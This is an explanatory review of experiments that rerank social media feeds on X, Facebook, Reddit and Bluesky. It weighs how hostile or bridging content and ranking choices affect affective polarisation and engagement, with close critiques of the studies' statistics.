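The 2020 experiments depended on Meta to change people's feeds. Outside researchers have since found two ways to do it themselves. They can pay people to switch between the feeds a service already offers, or alter a feed before it appears on screen with a browser extension, a small program that users add to a browser such as Chrome. An extension can show people rankings that no company offers, such as the feed ranked by stated preference that Milli and colleagues only simulated.

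### Changing a feed inside the browser

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the method. When a participant opens the feed, the service sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and passes it to the researchers' server. A language model there scores the text of each post, for example for hostility, and the server reorders the posts by score before the browser displays them. The extension can also insert short survey questions that look like posts, rewrite a post's text or change the number of likes it shows.

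A browser extension mostly works with posts that the service has already picked, so it adjusts an engagement-ranked feed instead of replacing the ranker. It also has no effect on phone apps, where most people use social media. Scoring posts slows the feed, which could itself put people off, so researchers give the control group the same delay.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the details.

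A language model first identified political posts and then checked each one for eight attitudes:

- hostility to the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. For example, a post would qualify if it called Republicans traitors, urged readers to drop Republican friends, rejected any compromise and cheered an attack on a party office, but a simple insult to Republicans would not be enough.

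The extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group. For another, it added extra hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group. Participants could still find the posts that had been moved down if they scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

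| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
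| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Two degrees on the feeling thermometer is about as much as American affective polarisation has grown in three years. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in what participants reported while using the feed. When they looked back on the week in the final survey, their emotions did not differ significantly from those of the control groups. Neither change to the feed affected how calm or excited people felt.

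The experiment's designers used a pilot with 70 people to plan for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of about 2 degrees, but the confidence intervals imply that the final survey had only about a 50% chance. Statistically significant estimates from an experiment with so little power tend to be too large. The direction of the effect is more certain, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, both as predicted, which would rarely happen by chance.

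The two effects were also about equal in size, which is odd. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, adding 23% more hostile posts should have had about a quarter of the effect of removing 91% of them. Feelings may respond more strongly to adding hostile posts than to removing them, or the true effects may differ from these imprecise estimates.

The result probably has little to do with participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find and answering accordingly. About three quarters said they had noticed no change in their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

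Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* gives two computer scientists' views on how the finding fits with the null results from Meta's 2020 experiments. Daniel Gayo Avello thought it directly challenged them. Walter Quattrociocchi thought it helped reconcile the mixed evidence, because changing which side's posts people see often has little effect, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable one.

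Quattrociocchi's reading fits the experiments' designs better. None of the three Meta experiments on the feed singled out hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues also accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Political posts made up 32% of what their participants saw, compared with about 14% in the Facebook experiments, so their extension had more political posts to act on.

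### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could change users' feeds without an extension because X let users choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of these users completed the final survey.

The researchers also asked which feed people had used before. About three quarters had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. This let them measure the effect of switching the ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off, which the Meta experiments had not done.

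| Effect in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not shift these opinions back.

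Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. On the ranked feed, conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the total to 17.1%, and posts from news outlets fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative political activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The 60% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from the minority of participants who let an extension record their feeds. Anyone who later turns the ranking off still follows those accounts and keeps reading their posts.

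The asymmetry could also reflect differences between users. Those who had picked the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little, but the researchers could not adjust for unmeasured traits. A desire for control, for example, might affect both which feed users chose and how they responded to it.

If the explanation about followed accounts is right, Meta's experiments could have missed effects on political opinions because their participants had already used the ranked feed for years. That does not explain the lack of an effect on affective polarisation, because switching the ranking on in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment did not change it either, with a margin of error of only about 0.035 standard deviations each way. X's ranking moved some people's opinions to the right, apparently mostly those of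 Republicans and independents, without measurably changing how they felt about the two parties.

This null result is compatible with the two-degree shift that Piccardi and colleagues found. Their extension removed nine tenths of the hostile posts, whereas X's two tabs differed much less. In Milli and colleagues' audit a few months earlier, the share of political tweets hostile to opponents was about seven percentage points higher in the ranked feed. Seven weeks with a few more hostile posts may have too small an effect for a survey to detect.

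The political direction of the effect depends on what X's ranker promoted in 2023, so it may not apply to other services or to X's current ranker.

### Ranking for what both sides value

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five ranking algorithms that promoted posts they hoped would improve relations between the political parties. Three of the algorithms came from a competition judged by academics, and the team chose the other two.

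Several of the rankers use a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts, relies on the same idea, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments. One of the challenge's rankers had a language model rate each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it. The post's score was the lower of the two ratings:

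| | Republican rating | Democratic rating | Sum | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Democratic senator | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Report on rural hospitals | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A ranker that added the ratings would give these invented posts the same score. Scoring each post by its lower rating would put the hospital report well ahead, because enthusiasm on one side can't make up for dislike on the other.

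The five rankers worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* sorts posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared outlook, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores come from classifiers built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts with the same average. It subtracts half the average score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and half the average score for toxicity, such as insults and threats.
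- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict ideas about the parties, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about politics and social issues with others that score at least 3 with both sides, and adds more if such posts make up less than 15% of the feed.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user already sees, up to 15% of the feed.

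The subtraction in the second ranker can reverse the order of posts. Suppose a moving personal story about a factory closure also contains abuse of the other party. It scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.6 for toxicity. A drier post on the same closure scores 0.3, 0 and 0. *Uprank Bridging* puts the abusive story first, by 0.5 to 0.3. With the subtraction, the story's score falls to 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0, and the drier post, still at 0.3, ranks above it.

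### What the five rankers changed

The table shows effects relative to the control group, which kept the ordinary feeds. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
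| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Of the five rankers, only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* significantly reduced polarisation on their own. The experiment was too small to establish that they worked better than the other three. Of the two rankers that used Jigsaw's scores, the one that subtracted toxicity had the larger estimated effect. Subtracting toxicity may have helped, but the difference could easily be chance.

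Across all five rankers, the gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. This change just misses significance at the 5% level, but the effect is significant on an index that combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. About half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which may be less welcome than greater warmth towards the other.

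Most other outcomes did not change significantly, including wellbeing, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence. Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even with *Add News*. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The fall in reported experience comes from questions about whether, in the previous two weeks on each service, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected badly or seen content they considered bad for the world. Two rankers, *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, account for most of the fall. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, suggests that news about the other party may be a "downer" and notes that the team had no proper cycle of user testing. Both rankers also inserted posts from accounts users had not chosen to follow.

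### How firm is the fall in polarisation?

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect runs from about 0.003 to 0.051 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in experience meets that threshold, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 0.02, does not.

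All five estimates point to lower polarisation, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because all five rankers were compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarised for unrelated reasons, every ranker would seem to have reduced polarisation. Other researchers' experiments provide better evidence. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with separate participants. In an earlier experiment by Ro'ee Levy, Facebook users who subscribed to news outlets from the other political side became about one degree less polarised.

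The effect is also small enough that the 2020 experiments could have failed to detect it, so the two sets of results may differ less than "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

Participants had used the rankers for less than six months when they answered the surveys. About 60% of the follow-up responses came from a survey the week before the November election. By then, three of the rankers had been running for around a month on X and Reddit, and for one or two weeks on Facebook. The final survey, in January, came after three to four and a half months. The experiment lasted far longer than ten days, but it did not measure the effects of a full six months of these feeds.

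More than 250,000 people began a screening survey, but only 17,095 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 53% of those completed either follow-up survey. Dropout rates were about the same in every group, so the comparison between the rankers and the control should be fair. But people willing to keep the extension installed for months for two five-dollar payments may not be typical of social media users.

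The participants were all American, most leaned Democratic, and the study took place around a bitter election. Among those who had not used X before the rankers started, polarisation fell by 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Perhaps the rankers worked mainly through X, though the group who had not used it was smaller and its estimate less precise. Questions placed in people's feeds also showed no effects, unlike those in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but they received few answers.

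### Would a platform-wide change do more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a company adopted such a ranker for everyone, because it would also cover phones, people would share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently.

The argument about phones is the easiest to check. Just over half of the participants said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, but the extension recorded an average of less than nine minutes a day on the three services combined. Some of the difference was time spent on other services, such as TikTok, and people estimate their own use badly. Even so, the rankers clearly reached only a small part of the participants' social media use.

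Ten times the exposure would not necessarily have ten times the effect. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, removing most hostile posts had about the same effect as adding a few. Extending the rankers to phones could also increase their drawbacks, including worse experiences and less time on Facebook.

Evidence is mixed on whether the effects of a less toxic feed spread from one user to another. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports that participants' own posts then became less toxic, although the extension did not hide those posts. If their friends responded in the same way, the effects would multiply.

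A later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller service that lets outsiders build feeds, did not find this. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how 2,000 users each spent eight weeks with an engagement-ranked, chronological or diversified feed. The engagement feed made people perceive more animosity between the parties, but it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. With so few users on each feed, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

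The third reason, about politicians and journalists, has the most potential but the least direct evidence. If parties adapt to a new ranking, as some told Facebook they had done after 2018, they may meet its criteria without serving its purpose. For example, if a classifier rewards personal stories, a campaign has a reason to open every attack with one.

Two problems with the challenge's classifiers illustrate the risk. The *Uprank Bridging* team planned to include a score for nuance but dropped it after finding that the classifier mostly responded to comment length. If a large service had used that score, people could have gained reach by writing longer comments. *Diverse Approval* used a language model to predict what Republicans and Democrats would value, and the team did not systematically check those predictions against real people.

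A service with enough users could avoid the guesswork by counting approval from people who usually disagree with each other, as Community Notes does. Such approval would be harder to fake than a respectful tone. Members of the team are now building ranking software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose such feeds.

### Does less hostility cost engagement?

Piccardi and colleagues concluded that a company could probably reduce polarisation with little effect on engagement, because none of their engagement measures changed significantly. Their data are too imprecise to support this. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. People shown more hostile posts did both at higher rates than the control group. These relative differences are large, and all are in the direction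 expected if reducing hostility lowers engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues provide clearer evidence that hiding toxic posts reduces engagement. When their browser extension hid these posts, people spent less time on the services and saw fewer adverts. Time on Facebook fell by about a tenth.

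Stray and colleagues describe their effects on engagement as small and sometimes positive. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. But the extension recorded an average of only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X, so the loss was nearly 7% and the gain almost 11%. Facebook would be very unlikely to accept such a loss.

The figure for X also needs checking. On all three services, the published effects on time for all five rankers together are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. That would be an unlikely coincidence, given that *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute, so there may be a mistake in the analysis. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives an increase of about 0.13 minutes a day on X, less than half the reported figure.

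Some of the separate results would survive such a correction. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation and raised time on X by 0.48 minutes a day, or about 16%. Stray and colleagues take the gains on X as evidence that some services do not yet have the best ranking for their own business, so some changes could benefit both the company and its users. But desktop time is only part of what matters to X. The experiment did not measure advertising revenue, and people may scroll for longer because the posts they came for are further down.

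The loss in engagement may depend on what replaces the hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This suggests that a feed could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones and lose little engagement. *Diverse Approval* tested a similar approach, which had no significant effect on time spent on Facebook but reduced time spent on X by 17%.

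More engagement does not always bring more polarisation. Switching on X's ranking made people use the service more without changing how they felt about the political parties. Northwestern University reports that Bluesky users with the diversified feed saw less toxic material and enjoyed the service more after the election.

Competition makes a loss of engagement harder for a company to accept. According to ProMarket, people who used an extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube spent some of the time they saved on other services, such as Reddit. A company that was alone in hiding such posts would lose some of its users' time to rivals. If all the large services did the same, users would have fewer alternatives, and each company would probably lose less.
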